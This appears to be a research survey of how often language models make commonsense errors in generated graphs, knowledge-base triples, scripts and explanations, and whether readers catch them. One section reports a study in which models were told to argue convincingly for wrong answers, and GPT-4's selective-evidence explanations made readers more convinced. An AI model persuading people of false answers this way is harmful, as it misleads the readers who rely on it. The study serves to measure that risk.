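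The format of the prompt can also change SeCA. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave the same GPT-3 model its examples either as plain text or as Python code. StCA was 33 in both cases, but SeCA was 7.1 with text and 15.4 with code. The model had the same knowledge of everyday life in both runs, so at least one of the SeCA scores measures it poorly.

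The GPT-4 results show only that, in 2023, a model could judge an argument correctly and still be unable to produce an acceptable graph from a short prompt. They don't measure how many of the graph's edges an ordinary adult would have rejected.

### Results since 2024

No published study appears to report StCA or SeCA for a model from 2025 or 2026. The newest scores seem to be from *MIDGARD* (Nair and Wang, 2024), which used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a baseline. With a single output per item, the baseline scored 23.7 on StCA and 7.6 on SeCA, so about two-thirds of its well-formed graphs were semantically incorrect. These scores are close to the older GPT-3.5 results.

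ExplaGraphs still appears in recent papers, but usually for a different task. In *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026), the model receives a finished graph and must determine whether the two statements support or contradict each other. *TAGLAS* (2024) describes the same task with 2,766 graphs, the size of the original training and development sets combined. The score is the percentage of correct answers. A high score means that a model can interpret graphs that people wrote, but it is not evidence that the model writes good graphs itself.

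Newer models probably break the rules of form less often than GPT-4 did in 2023. *Are LLMs Truly Graph-Savvy?* (Demirci, Kerur and Singh, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested fifteen models on generating other kinds of graphs, such as delivery networks and quantum circuits. The smaller Llama models often violated basic structural rules, while the Claude models got the structure right but made mistakes with more complex logical rules. Those tasks don't involve everyday knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether failures of meaning have become rarer too.

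The old figures are therefore best cited with the model and date. T5-large's 32% is a reasonable estimate of how often a fine-tuned model from 2022 wrote a well-formed graph that didn't convey the right stance. GPT-4's SeCA of 2 to 14 mostly reflects a prompt that left out the rules, and it shouldn't be cited as a commonsense error rate for GPT-4 or any later model.

Rerunning the test on a current model would not fully solve the problem. The development set has been public for years, so a new model's training data may include the answers, and the classifier would still give only one verdict per graph. A better test would state the rules in the prompt, use new debate topics, and ask people to judge each edge separately. Human-written graphs have 4.3 edges on average, so 400 items would have about 1,700 edges. With three judges per edge, that is roughly 5,000 short judgments, far fewer than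 the 41,000 spans workers marked for Scarecrow.

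## How often do they occur in other structured outputs?

Researchers have judged individual triples in generated commonsense knowledge bases, which are large collections of triples about everyday life. In 2021, people rejected about 19% of the triples GPT-3 wrote for one such knowledge base. For scripts of everyday activities, the published figures count corrections, many of which were harmless. In a 2026 test, GPT-5.1 produced fully acceptable sets of matched sentences 17% of the time with a plain prompt and 75% with extra reasoning and feedback, but the test checked much more than common sense.

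### Commonsense knowledge bases

ATOMIC is a collection of 877,000 triples that crowd workers wrote about everyday events. Each triple links an event, such as "X goes to the store", to a cause, an effect or someone's reaction. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned OpenAI's first GPT model on these triples so that it could complete a new triple when given an event and the type of link. Crowd workers then judged whether the completed triples were plausible.

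When the model always picked the most probable token, 77.5% of the ratings were favorable, compared with 86.2% for human-written triples. The model's scores varied widely by relation. It scored 92% on how a person would feel after an event and 53% on what would happen to that person, compared with 95% and 84% for human-written triples.

A second version, which Bosselut and colleagues trained on ConceptNet, reached 91.7%, but about 41% of its triples were copies from the training data. A random sample of the new triples includes "mango; is a; fruit" and "finger; at location; your finger". An annotator marked the finger triple as implausible, and did the same for "dust; at location; fridge", although that one is arguably plausible because dust collects on top of fridges.

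In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) built a larger collection, with 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, and used a clearer rating scale. Three workers labeled each triple as often true, sometimes true, far-fetched or invalid, and the first two labels counted as acceptance. By majority vote, the workers accepted 91.3% of the human-written triples, 36.6% of those generated by GPT-2 XL, 73.0% of those generated by GPT-3, and 84.5% of those generated by a fine-tuned BART model with less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters.

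GPT-2 XL's low score is an imperfect measure of its common sense, because the model had to complete the triples without seeing any examples. On the relation "hindered by", which covers what could prevent an event, people found only 1.3% of its answers plausible. After fine-tuning on ATOMIC 2020, its overall acceptance rate rose to 72.5%, although none of the test events appeared in the fine-tuning data.

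Some rejections also reflect the instructions given to the workers who wrote the triples. Hwang and colleagues had asked them for creative but feasible uses of everyday objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. The judges accepted only 82.3% of the triples about object uses, probably because they found the unusual ones far-fetched. A rejected triple is therefore not always a commonsense error.

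#### GPT-3 and the critic

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to write a knowledge base. The largest version generated 165,000 events. A smaller, cheaper version then wrote ten completions per event for each of seven relations, such as what the person involved needed beforehand or what might prevent the event. Removing duplicates left about 6.5 million triples.

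Three crowd workers judged each triple in a sample of 3,000. They accepted 78.5% and rejected 18.7%, and the rest got no verdict. For human-written triples with the same relations, they accepted 86.8% and rejected 11.3%.

West and colleagues then trained a critic, which is a separate model that scores or filters the outputs of the generating model. They collected human verdicts on 10,000 of GPT-3's triples and used 8,000 of them to fine-tune RoBERTa to predict whether a person would accept a triple. Discarding the triples with the lowest scores gave the following results:

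| Triples | Share discarded | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 0% | 78.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-3, filtered | about 20% | 88.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3, filtered | about 32% | 91.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-3, filtered | about 54% | 95.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3, filtered | about 62% | 96.4% | 2.7% |
| Human-written | – | 86.8% | 11.3% |

By these figures, the mildest filter removed about 60% of the bad triples and only about 11% of the acceptable ones. The strictest filter removed about 94% of the bad triples, but also roughly half of the acceptable ones. That loss is tolerable when a model can easily write millions more. It would be a serious problem for a system that has to explain one particular answer, since the filter might reject every candidate.

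The discarded triples had two main kinds of fault. In some, the event made no sense by itself, as in "PersonX has a fire in the bath". In others, both halves made sense but didn't fit together, as when "X is wearing a shirt" was given as a result of "X cannot find his shirt". A critic given only the events could find some of the bad triples. It scored 86.2 on a ranking measure where random guessing gets 79.3 and the full critic got 94.0.

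Filtering the triples also improved a model trained on them. West and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the most strictly filtered triples and tested it on new human-written events. People accepted 87.5% of its completions, compared with 78.4% after training on the unfiltered triples and 73.3% for GPT-3 itself.

#### Audits of newer knowledge bases

No comparable audit seems to exist for everyday knowledge written by a model from 2025 or 2026. The recent audits cover encyclopedic knowledge bases, which mostly contain facts about people, films, companies and places.

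*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes 100 million triples that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated. An automatic check of 1,000 of them labeled 75.5% true and 19.5% false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were correct and 14% were wrong. Some of the others were impossible to judge because they were incomprehensible.

Most of the false triples are probably errors of encyclopedic fact, but a few entries are stranger. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) lists the occupations recorded for only one gender, including "casino", "cryptocurrency" and "beauty pageant". A casino is not an occupation, though a reader can guess what the triple should have been, as with "fast food; has context; salads". GPT-4.1 may not have made all of these errors, because a program later merged relations with similar names.

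The next version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), did much better. Human checkers compared 200 of its 38 million triples with evidence from the web and found 94.5% true and 2.0% false. Only four triples were false, so the actual share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Neither audit counts commonsense errors separately.

### Scripts of everyday activities

A script lists the steps in an everyday activity, with arrows showing which steps must come before others. When baking a cake, one can gather the ingredients and turn on the oven in either order, so no arrow connects those steps. Like an explanation graph, a script can't contain a cycle.

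For *proScript*, Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) collected 6,414 scripts from crowd workers and used about half to fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. Given an activity and a number of steps, the model generated the steps and the arrows between them. For 250 activities in the test set, two crowd workers each corrected the model's script, and the researchers counted every step or arrow the workers added, deleted or replaced.

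People made an average of 4.97 edits to each of the model's scripts and 2.98 to each human-written one. These counts exaggerate the number of mistakes, because inserting one missing step can require several changes to the arrows between steps. About 70% of the edits to the model's scripts affected arrows. Many edits were also matters of taste, which is presumably why people made so many to the human-written scripts.

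To find out what the edits meant, Sakaguchi and colleagues classified the revisions in 40 scripts that the workers had changed. They treated three kinds as crucial errors:

- **Wrong order** made up 16% of the revisions. In one script, a person gets out of the car and then drives to the zoo.
- **Irrelevant or repeated steps** made up 11%. One script has someone put clothes in the dryer, place clothes into the dryer, and then dry the clothes.
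- **Missing steps** made up 5%. In one script, a traveler waits for the plane and then exits it, without ever getting on.

Most of the other revisions were harmless. Some added detail, such as opening the bedroom door on the way to the kitchen. Others reordered steps whose order depends on the situation, such as getting a visa, which a traveler may do before the flight or on arrival. About 5% of the revisions made the script worse.

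The percentages fit a total of 38 revisions, which would mean six cases of wrong order, four of irrelevant or repeated steps and two of missing steps. With so few cases, the ranking of the three kinds is uncertain. The sample included only scripts that needed changes, so the percentages aren't error rates for scripts in general. In human-written scripts, 10% of the revisions fixed a wrong order, and none fixed a missing or irrelevant step.

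A separate test supports the idea that ordering the steps is hard. The researchers gave another T5 model the correct steps in random order and asked it only for the arrows. About 76% of its arrows matched the reference script, compared with 90% for people. Some mismatches must have been acceptable alternatives, as in the visa case, but that is also true of the human answers.

A later example from Nair and Wang still has a problem with order. The script, generated from a prompt written as computer code, has no arrow from deciding to run errands to driving off and doing them.

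### Matched sentences of graded plausibility

The newest evidence comes from *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for psychologists who study how people use their knowledge of everyday events. These psychologists need sentences that differ only in plausibility. The researchers asked six models to write such sentences for 60 verbs. Each set has four sentences with the same action, object, instrument and place but different actors.

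For the verb "catch", the shared scene is catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. A goalie is a clearly plausible actor, a referee is somewhat plausible, a hockey player is somewhat implausible, and a ballerina is clearly implausible.

A set counted as fully acceptable only if it met three conditions:

- All four actors were at the intended level of plausibility.
- The scene was typical, easy to picture, and suitable for all four levels.
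- A viewer could tell the actors' jobs apart in photographs, because some experiments use pictures.

GPT-5.1 met all three conditions for 16.7% of the verbs (10 of 60) with the plain prompt, which already contained detailed instructions and asked for a reason for each choice of actor. Adding a scratchpad, in which the model worked through the whole task before answering, raised the rate to 28.3% (17 of 60). With both the scratchpad and up to three rounds of feedback from an evaluator model, the rate was 75.0% (45 of 60). Feedback alone raised it to 40.0%.

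The gain from the scratchpad alone is only seven sets, so part of it could be chance. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, dropped from 11.7% to 3.3% when it used a scratchpad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28.3% with the scratchpad and 74.5% after feedback, almost the same as GPT-5.1. The four open models all scored below 7% with the same scratchpad prompt and no feedback.

#### What the failures were

Many of the failures were not commonsense errors. For "break", a model chose a glazier and a home renovation contractor, who both had the right level of plausibility but would look alike in a photograph. When judged only on plausibility, GPT-5.1 got all four actors right in 51.7% of sets with the scratchpad and 86.7% after feedback.

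These success rates for sets of four understate how often individual sentences were right. If every sentence had an equal and independent chance of being right, a rate of 51.7% for sets of four would correspond to about 85% for single sentences, and a rate of 86.7% to about 96%.

A misplaced actor isn't always a commonsense error either. Two of the four sentences are meant to be implausible, so a set also fails if an actor meant to be implausible, such as the hockey player, is too plausible. The mistake that matters for explanations is presenting an implausible actor as plausible.

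Human ratings give a rough idea of how often this happened. Eight student researchers rated 120 sentences from 30 sets. They judged sentences that were meant to be clearly plausible to be implausible about 7% of the time, and those meant to be somewhat plausible about 25% of the time. The sets were deliberately chosen to include both good and failed ones, so these figures don't give any one model's error rate.

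The share of fully acceptable sets also varied by verb. Across all models and methods, it was 42% for "throw" but only 3% for "tickle" and "pay". Baghel and colleagues point out that no particular occupation goes with tickling or paying, so the clearly plausible sentence has no obvious actor. This is a problem with the task more than with the models' knowledge.

#### How far to trust the 75%

GPT-5.1 also made the judgments behind all these acceptance rates, and it appears to have supplied the feedback. The revisions may therefore have made the sets more acceptable to GPT-5.1 without improving them by human standards.

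Results from a second judge give some support to the worry that the large gain from feedback may mostly reflect the use of one model as both coach and judge. When Qwen3-30B judged GPT-5.1's sets, the acceptance rate was 51.7% with the scratchpad alone and 41.7% after feedback. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's sets, the rate rose only slightly, from 51.7% to 56.4%. Qwen3-30B agreed with the human raters almost as closely as GPT-5.1 did, so its judgments are hard to dismiss. People could test this by comparing the sets from before and after feedback without knowing which was which.

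GPT-5.1 agreed with the human raters on plausibility about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was much less reliable near the boundary between plausible and implausible. It was the best of the evaluators, yet it correctly placed only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences and 30% of the somewhat plausible ones, compared with 93% at each extreme. People disagreed most about the somewhat implausible sentences. Every set contains a sentence from each of the two middle levels, so a judgment about a whole set is less certain than one about the goalie or ballerina example.

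### Why the rates can't share a scale

People or models judged a different unit for each kind of output: one triple for knowledge bases, one edit for scripts, and a set of four for the matched sentences. If GPT-3's triples had been randomly grouped into sets of four, and a set had passed only when people accepted every triple, about 38% of the sets would have passed (0.785⁴). That is more than twice GPT-5.1's 16.7% with the plain prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had better common sense.

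The standards also differ in strictness. Hwang and colleagues accepted any triple that is sometimes true, while Baghel and colleagues required each actor to have one exact level of plausibility, a good scene and a recognizable job. The script editors could change anything, including wording that was already fine.

The models were also released years apart. The triples about everyday life come from models released between 2018 and 2021, and the scripts in the edit counts come from a version of T5. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much newer, but none of these studies tested them on the older tasks. A trend line through the three sets of results would therefore mix progress in the models with changes in the task and judges.

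Comparisons within one study are safer because the same kind of judge applied the same standard. In one 2021 study, crowd workers rejected 18.7% of GPT-3's unfiltered triples and 11.3% of the human-written ones, a fairly small gap.

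## How often do they occur in free-text explanations, and do readers notice?

Researchers have rarely counted commonsense errors in free-text explanations. Most have asked people whether an explanation is acceptable, and some have searched for explanations that contradict each other. In 2021, at least two of three raters rejected about 22% of GPT-3's explanations of everyday questions, though an explanation can be unacceptable without being false. In a 2023 search, one model produced contradictory explanations on 13% of test items. These rates describe models released between 2018 and 2020, so they are not estimates for current chatbots.

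Readers miss errors even when they are paid to check for them. In a 2024 experiment, explanations from GPT-4 made people noticeably more convinced of wrong answers, while explanations from two other models had little effect.

### Learning to explain from examples

CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes correct answers but no explanations. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write them. Each worker saw a question, the choices and the correct answer, highlighted the relevant words, and wrote a short explanation. The first version of the resulting dataset, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), covers about 8,600 questions.

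Rajani and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's first GPT model to imitate the workers, and called the system CAGE. Its explanations were useful to another program. A model that read them along with the questions answered 72.6% correctly on the development set, compared with 63.8% for a model without them. Yet some of the explanations are plainly false:

- "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar"
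- "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing"
- "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens"

All three are wrong because of the word "only". Jars do hold pickles and knitting can be relaxing, but neither excludes everything else. CAGE probably learned this pattern from the crowd workers' explanations. Rajani and colleagues deleted explanations that merely called the answer the only correct or obvious option, and had workers write new ones. Others got through, including one in which a worker justified the answer "confession" with the commonsense error that it is "the only vocal action". One worker wrote each explanation and simple filters did most of the checking, whereas three people verified every graph in ExplaGraphs.

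Rajani and colleagues don't report how many explanations were false, but they did test whether people could pick the right choice from an explanation without seeing the question. People matched the model's answer 42% of the time with CAGE's explanations and the correct answer 52% of the time with human-written ones. Most of the study's experiments used an early version of CommonsenseQA with three choices per question instead of the later five, so random guessing would give about 33%. The test measures how strongly an explanation points to an answer, not whether it is true. For example, the false claim that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens still points readers to "dresser drawers".

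### Explaining nonsense

For the shared task *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers wrote about 12,000 pairs of statements, such as "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". Systems had to pick out the nonsensical statement, choose the best of three reasons why it made no sense, and write a reason themselves.

The best systems did nearly as well as people on the two multiple-choice tasks. They picked the nonsensical statement 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.1% for people, and the right reason 95.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for people. The wrong reasons were supposed to make sense on their own, like "An elephant cannot eat a fridge", so a system had to distinguish relevant truths from irrelevant ones.

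Writing a reason was harder. Three crowd workers scored each system's reasons for 100 statements from 0 to 3. A reason scored 0 if it was ungrammatical, incomprehensible or unrelated, 1 if it merely negated or paraphrased the statement, 2 if it was relevant with minor flaws, and 3 if it was a solid explanation. The best of the 17 systems averaged 2.10, and human-written reasons averaged 2.58. The scale has no score for a reason that is fluent, relevant and false, such as "a fridge is much bigger than an elephant", so the averages can't be converted into a rate of commonsense errors.

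Ji and colleagues looked more closely at failures on data from the same task. Their system searched ConceptNet for "bridge concepts", which link the statement to a possible explanation, and passed the best ones to GPT-2. For a statement about a school that opens for summer, "vacation" would be a good bridge. Five annotators compared the system's explanations with those of an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 statements. In 26 cases the system's explanation lost, and the researchers sorted the failures into four types:

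| Type | Share of the 26 | Statement to explain | System's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts | 26.9% | The simplest carbohydrates are amino acid. | Alkaloids are not found in bread. |
| Overstatement | 19.2% | Less people seek knowledge. | People don't seek knowledge. |
| Chaotic sentence | 11.5% | Giving assistance is for revenge. | If you help someone, you are grateful. |
| Repetition | 7.7% | She begins working for relaxation. | People work to relax, not relax. |

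These shares correspond to seven, five, three and two cases, or 17 in total. The paper doesn't explain what was wrong with the other nine.

The 26 in 100 is also not an error rate, because it depends on what GPT-2 wrote for the same statement, so a true explanation could lose to a better one and a false one could win if the other was worse. The types also don't separate commonsense errors from other faults. The overstatement in the table is a commonsense error, since many people seek knowledge. The "chaotic" sentence is one too, because it is readable but assigns the gratitude to the wrong person.

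Older kinds of model, trained on the task without pretraining on large amounts of general text, made much worse errors. Given a statement about buying popcorn and a knife at the cinema, one of them answered "A fridge is not a place to store groceries." GPT-2 gave the dull but true answer that you don't buy popcorn and a knife at the cinema.

### What raters accepted from GPT-3

By 2021, researchers could get explanations from a much larger model without training it for the task. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few solved examples, followed by a new question and its correct answer. Three crowd workers judged each of 250 explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. All three accepted 46.3% of the explanations, and at least two accepted 77.9%.

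For about 32% of the explanations, two workers accepted the explanation and one objected. If a commonsense error is something almost any adult would reject, most of these objections are probably about something else. Plain commonsense errors would then appear in at most 22% of the explanations, if the workers noticed them.

Other ratings suggest that falsehood was not the main problem. Workers judged the truth of each explanation without seeing the question, on what appears to be a scale from −1 (generally false) to 1 (generally true). GPT-3's explanations averaged 0.8, compared with 0.5 for human-written ones in CoS-E and 0.6 for those in ECQA, a later collection for the same test. The CoS-E figure covers only 131 of 250 explanations, because workers said they needed more information to judge the rest.

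Across all the explanations, including those for a second task, acceptability had a correlation of only 0.17 with truth, compared with 0.31 for grammar. Workers rated most of the explanations as true, and so little variation in the truth ratings can lower the correlation. Still, an acceptance rate is a poor substitute for a count of false statements.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with example explanations from CoS-E, workers preferred GPT-3's explanation to the CoS-E one in 44.8% of comparisons. The share rose to 78.9% when the researchers wrote the examples themselves. With the CoS-E examples, GPT-3 also copied a misspelled phrase that recurs in the collection, "rivers flow trough valleys". Some of the strange explanations from models trained on CoS-E may therefore be imitations of strange explanations in the collection.

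### Explanations that contradict each other

A model sometimes explains one answer by stating that snowboarding is done outside, and another by stating that it is not. At least one of these statements must be false, so the contradiction reveals an error without anyone having to rate the explanations. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, built a program that searches for such pairs.

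They tested a 2018 model trained on e-SNLI, a collection of human-written explanations for a task about pairs of sentences. In this task, a system reads a premise, such as "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", and a second sentence, the hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The search had four steps:

1. The model explains its answer for a premise and hypothesis.
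2. A program turns the explanation into statements that contradict it. It either deletes a "not" or moves the content into a sentence pattern typical of a different answer. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. A second model, trained to work backward from explanations, writes a new hypothesis that might prompt one of these statements.
4. The original model explains its answer for the same premise and the new hypothesis. The program then checks whether the explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

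The search produced 1,044 contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items, and 540 of those pairs were distinct. Some of the new hypotheses were garbled, such as one about a kid "riding a helmet". The researchers checked 100 distinct pairs by hand and found that 82% had a realistic hypothesis. This implies about 443 valid pairs, or 4.5 for every 100 test items.

In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) added more ways to create a contradiction: inserting a "not", replacing an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or swapping the final noun for an unrelated one. They ran both the older search and the new one on WT5-base, a version of T5 that writes explanations. The older search succeeded on 2.19% of the e-SNLI items in ten days, while the new one succeeded on 12.88% in 40 minutes. Most of the contradictions went against common sense, as in "A water buffalo is a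 plant" and, from another model, "A dog is a bird".

The sixfold difference between the searches, on the same model and test, shows how much the count depends on how thorough the search is. Neither figure measures how often a user would see such an error. The searches choose inputs likely to make the model contradict itself, which raises the count, but they miss any contradiction that their rules don't cover or that the model words differently, which lowers it.

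Jang and colleagues also asked people whether explanations justified the answers. The table compares these ratings, on 200 explanations per model and collection, with the results of the new search:

| Model | Trained on | People said it justified the answer | Search found a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | CoS-E | 46% | 0.42% of items |
| WT5-base | CoS-E | 55% | 0.95% of items |
| NILE | e-SNLI | 83% | 3.13% of items |
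| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 80% | 12.88% of items |

People liked the CoS-E explanations least, yet the search found the fewest contradictions there. One likely reason is that on CoS-E the search changed only the two wrong choices and kept the question and correct answer fixed, so the model's explanation was unlikely to change. Consistency is also weak evidence of truth, since a model that always claimed pickles are the only thing found in jars would never contradict itself about what jars contain.

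### Do readers catch the errors?

Contradictions are hard to find by reading. Camburu and colleagues tried three times to find some by hand and failed each time, although their program found hundreds. Users are even less likely to notice, because the two statements appear in answers to different questions. A claim such as "A dog is a bird" should be easier to spot, since it is absurd on its own.

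People who rate explanations for pay don't always read them carefully. Jang and colleagues found that many of their workers ticked "yes" for most explanations without much thought, and agreement on the CoS-E explanations was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.06). They then hid two explanations with obvious answers in every batch of ten and threw out batches in which a worker got either one wrong. Kappa rose to 0.34. Ratings collected without such checks may therefore make explanations look better than they are. Workers who look for errors also disagree about them, and agreement on commonsense errors was low in Scarecrow.

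Careful selection of raters doesn't fully solve the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues required workers to pass an exam, but all three raters accepted a muddled explanation about a man who removes a shelf from a bookcase to make room for tall books. In GPT-3's explanation, a bookcase full of hardcovers might have to be removed to make room for other things, which would leave the books with nowhere to go. A charitable reader presumably sees "bookcase", "hardcover" and "make room", and infers the sensible explanation.

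The same study suggests more broadly that overall approval can hide errors. When GPT-3 had to choose an answer itself, it got only about half of the questions right. Its explanations of the correct answer scored lower for the questions it got wrong than for those it got right, both on truth (0.7 against 0.9) and on support for the answer (0.3 against 0.7), but average acceptability was the same. The instructions may have contributed, because the workers saw only the correct answer and had to treat it as correct even if they disagreed.

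#### Arguments for wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a bad explanation changes what a reader believes. They took 500 everyday questions from ECQA and chose a "second-best" answer to each, one only slightly worse than the correct answer. They then told GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct.

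For each item, three crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation. They could choose 1, 3 or 5.

| Explanation written by | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

All three changes were statistically significant, but GPT-4's was much larger than the others. Each step on the scale is worth two points, so GPT-4's effect is equivalent to about 29 of every 100 ratings moving up one step, compared with 5 for GPT-3.5 and 3 for Claude.

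GPT-4's explanations may not have been more persuasive than the other models'. People gave the "before" ratings without having read any explanation, and the wrong answers were apparently the same for all three models, so these ratings should have been about equal. But the GPT-4 group started 0.7 to 0.8 points lower, a gap larger than any of the effects, and remained less convinced after reading than the other two groups were at the start. Its ratings may simply have had more room to rise. Ajwani and colleagues also report poor agreement between raters, which adds to the uncertainty.

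The experiment also lacked a comparison with empty explanations. Some people may raise their rating just because they read a confident paragraph. Ajwani and colleagues suggest testing this in future work.

The results are weak evidence that readers overlooked commonsense errors. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation supporting "trouble", an answer many adults would readily accept. The researchers chose wrong answers that were nearly right, so the results don't show whether a fluent explanation could persuade readers to accept one of the absurd options for that question, such as "Canada".

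Most of the persuasion probably came from true statements. Readers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, though the researchers didn't independently check the facts. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the tactics, and it labeled 79% of GPT-4's explanations for these questions as using selective evidence. The typical fault was a conclusion that the facts don't support, which a reader can't detect by checking the facts one at a time.

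#### Chatbots from 2025

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge newer systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Three academics assessed the chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. Most of the prompts concerned facts and events, but a few of the failures involved everyday planning. The study gives no error rate.

One user wanted to see cherry blossoms in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, suggested three blossom festivals that take place at other times. It mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. DeepSeek, asked to plan a journey to a meeting, allowed spare time before the departure but none before the meeting. Both plans look helpful at a glance, but each misses an unstated requirement about time.

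The evaluators' written comments were often superficial and sometimes didn't match their scores. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that as the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure and accepted well-written but wrong answers. This is plausible and fits the experience with crowd workers. But the researchers changed the prompts and the rating form in every round, so they can't separate the effects of growing fatigue from those of the changing tasks, and three evaluators are too few to show how common the habit is.

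## Do the strongest current models still make commonsense errors?

Yes, in 2026 tests, leading models often overlooked requirements that people take for granted, especially the need to bring an object along. They also acted on such requirements when none existed. The most careful tests covered models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. In a November 2026 test of elementary questions, the five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but very few of the questions were about common sense.

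### The car-wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the car-wash question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The poster had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, and all four recommended walking.

The usual reasons for walking are true. Fifty meters is a short distance, and leaving the car at home saves fuel. The error is overlooking that the car has to make the trip too.

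Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with a distance of 100 meters, and it recommended walking every time. Jo then repeated the test with various added instructions and sorted the reasoning in all 58 wrong answers. In about 70% of them, the model treated the question as one about distance, and in about 20% it added that walking saves fuel or helps the environment. In the other 10% or so, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. In one of these answers, it told the user to walk there and then drive through the wash bay.

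Opper, which sells access to many models, ran a larger test within days of the post (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five answered correctly every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were. Across these repeat runs, 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were correct.

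Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from early 2025, got a perfect score on this question, while the much newer GPT-5.2 failed all ten times. A perfect score on this one question is therefore poor evidence of a model's general ability.

Sound explanations were rarer than correct answers. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving, but its explanation was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than driving 50 meters. On each of the next ten runs, it gave the same explanation but chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", although the car would still be at home.

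The question was also put to 10,000 people through Rapidata, a firm that collects human judgments, and 71.5% of them chose driving. That share is lower than expected if almost any adult knows the answer, but many people probably answered after only a glance at the question. It's hard to believe that more than a quarter of adults think a car can be washed without being there. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers out of ten. Its three wrong answers still matter, because people turn to a chatbot for better advice than a hurried guess.

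### Hidden preconditions beyond the car wash

One question can't show whether a model has a general weakness. This question also became famous, so later models may have seen the answer in training. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues built two larger tests of hidden preconditions.

The first test is the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. In its 142 main prompts, a tempting cue suggests one action, but a hidden precondition requires another. The cue might be a short distance, a quick method, a low price, or a service that sounds right for the job.

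Fourteen models answered these main prompts correctly 84.2% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The average was only 61.5% on prompts that required an object to be present, as at the car wash, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other four families of precondition. Some capable models did no better than average on the presence prompts: GPT-5.4 (60.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.0%) and DeepSeek R1 (57.8%). Llama 4 Scout answered 29.4% of them correctly.

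The strength of the cue also affected accuracy. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions with the same precondition but a different cue, and accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. If the models had treated the precondition as decisive, the cue's strength would have made no difference.

Another language model graded the answers, and two human annotators agreed with about 90% of its grades in a sample of 300. Grading errors could easily explain differences of a few points between models. They are less likely to explain a drop of 20 points or more on the presence prompts, where 12 of the 14 models had their lowest scores.

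### Why correct answers can mislead

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash question and similar questions about gas stations and tire shops without taking the car into account. Its fault would show only in a case like the gift-card errand, where the car isn't needed.

HOB includes 141 prompts rewritten so that the precondition no longer applies. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, which suggests that some models favor the cautious action whether or not the precondition applies. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by about ten words in length on average, and often in other details, so those differences may have caused the drop.

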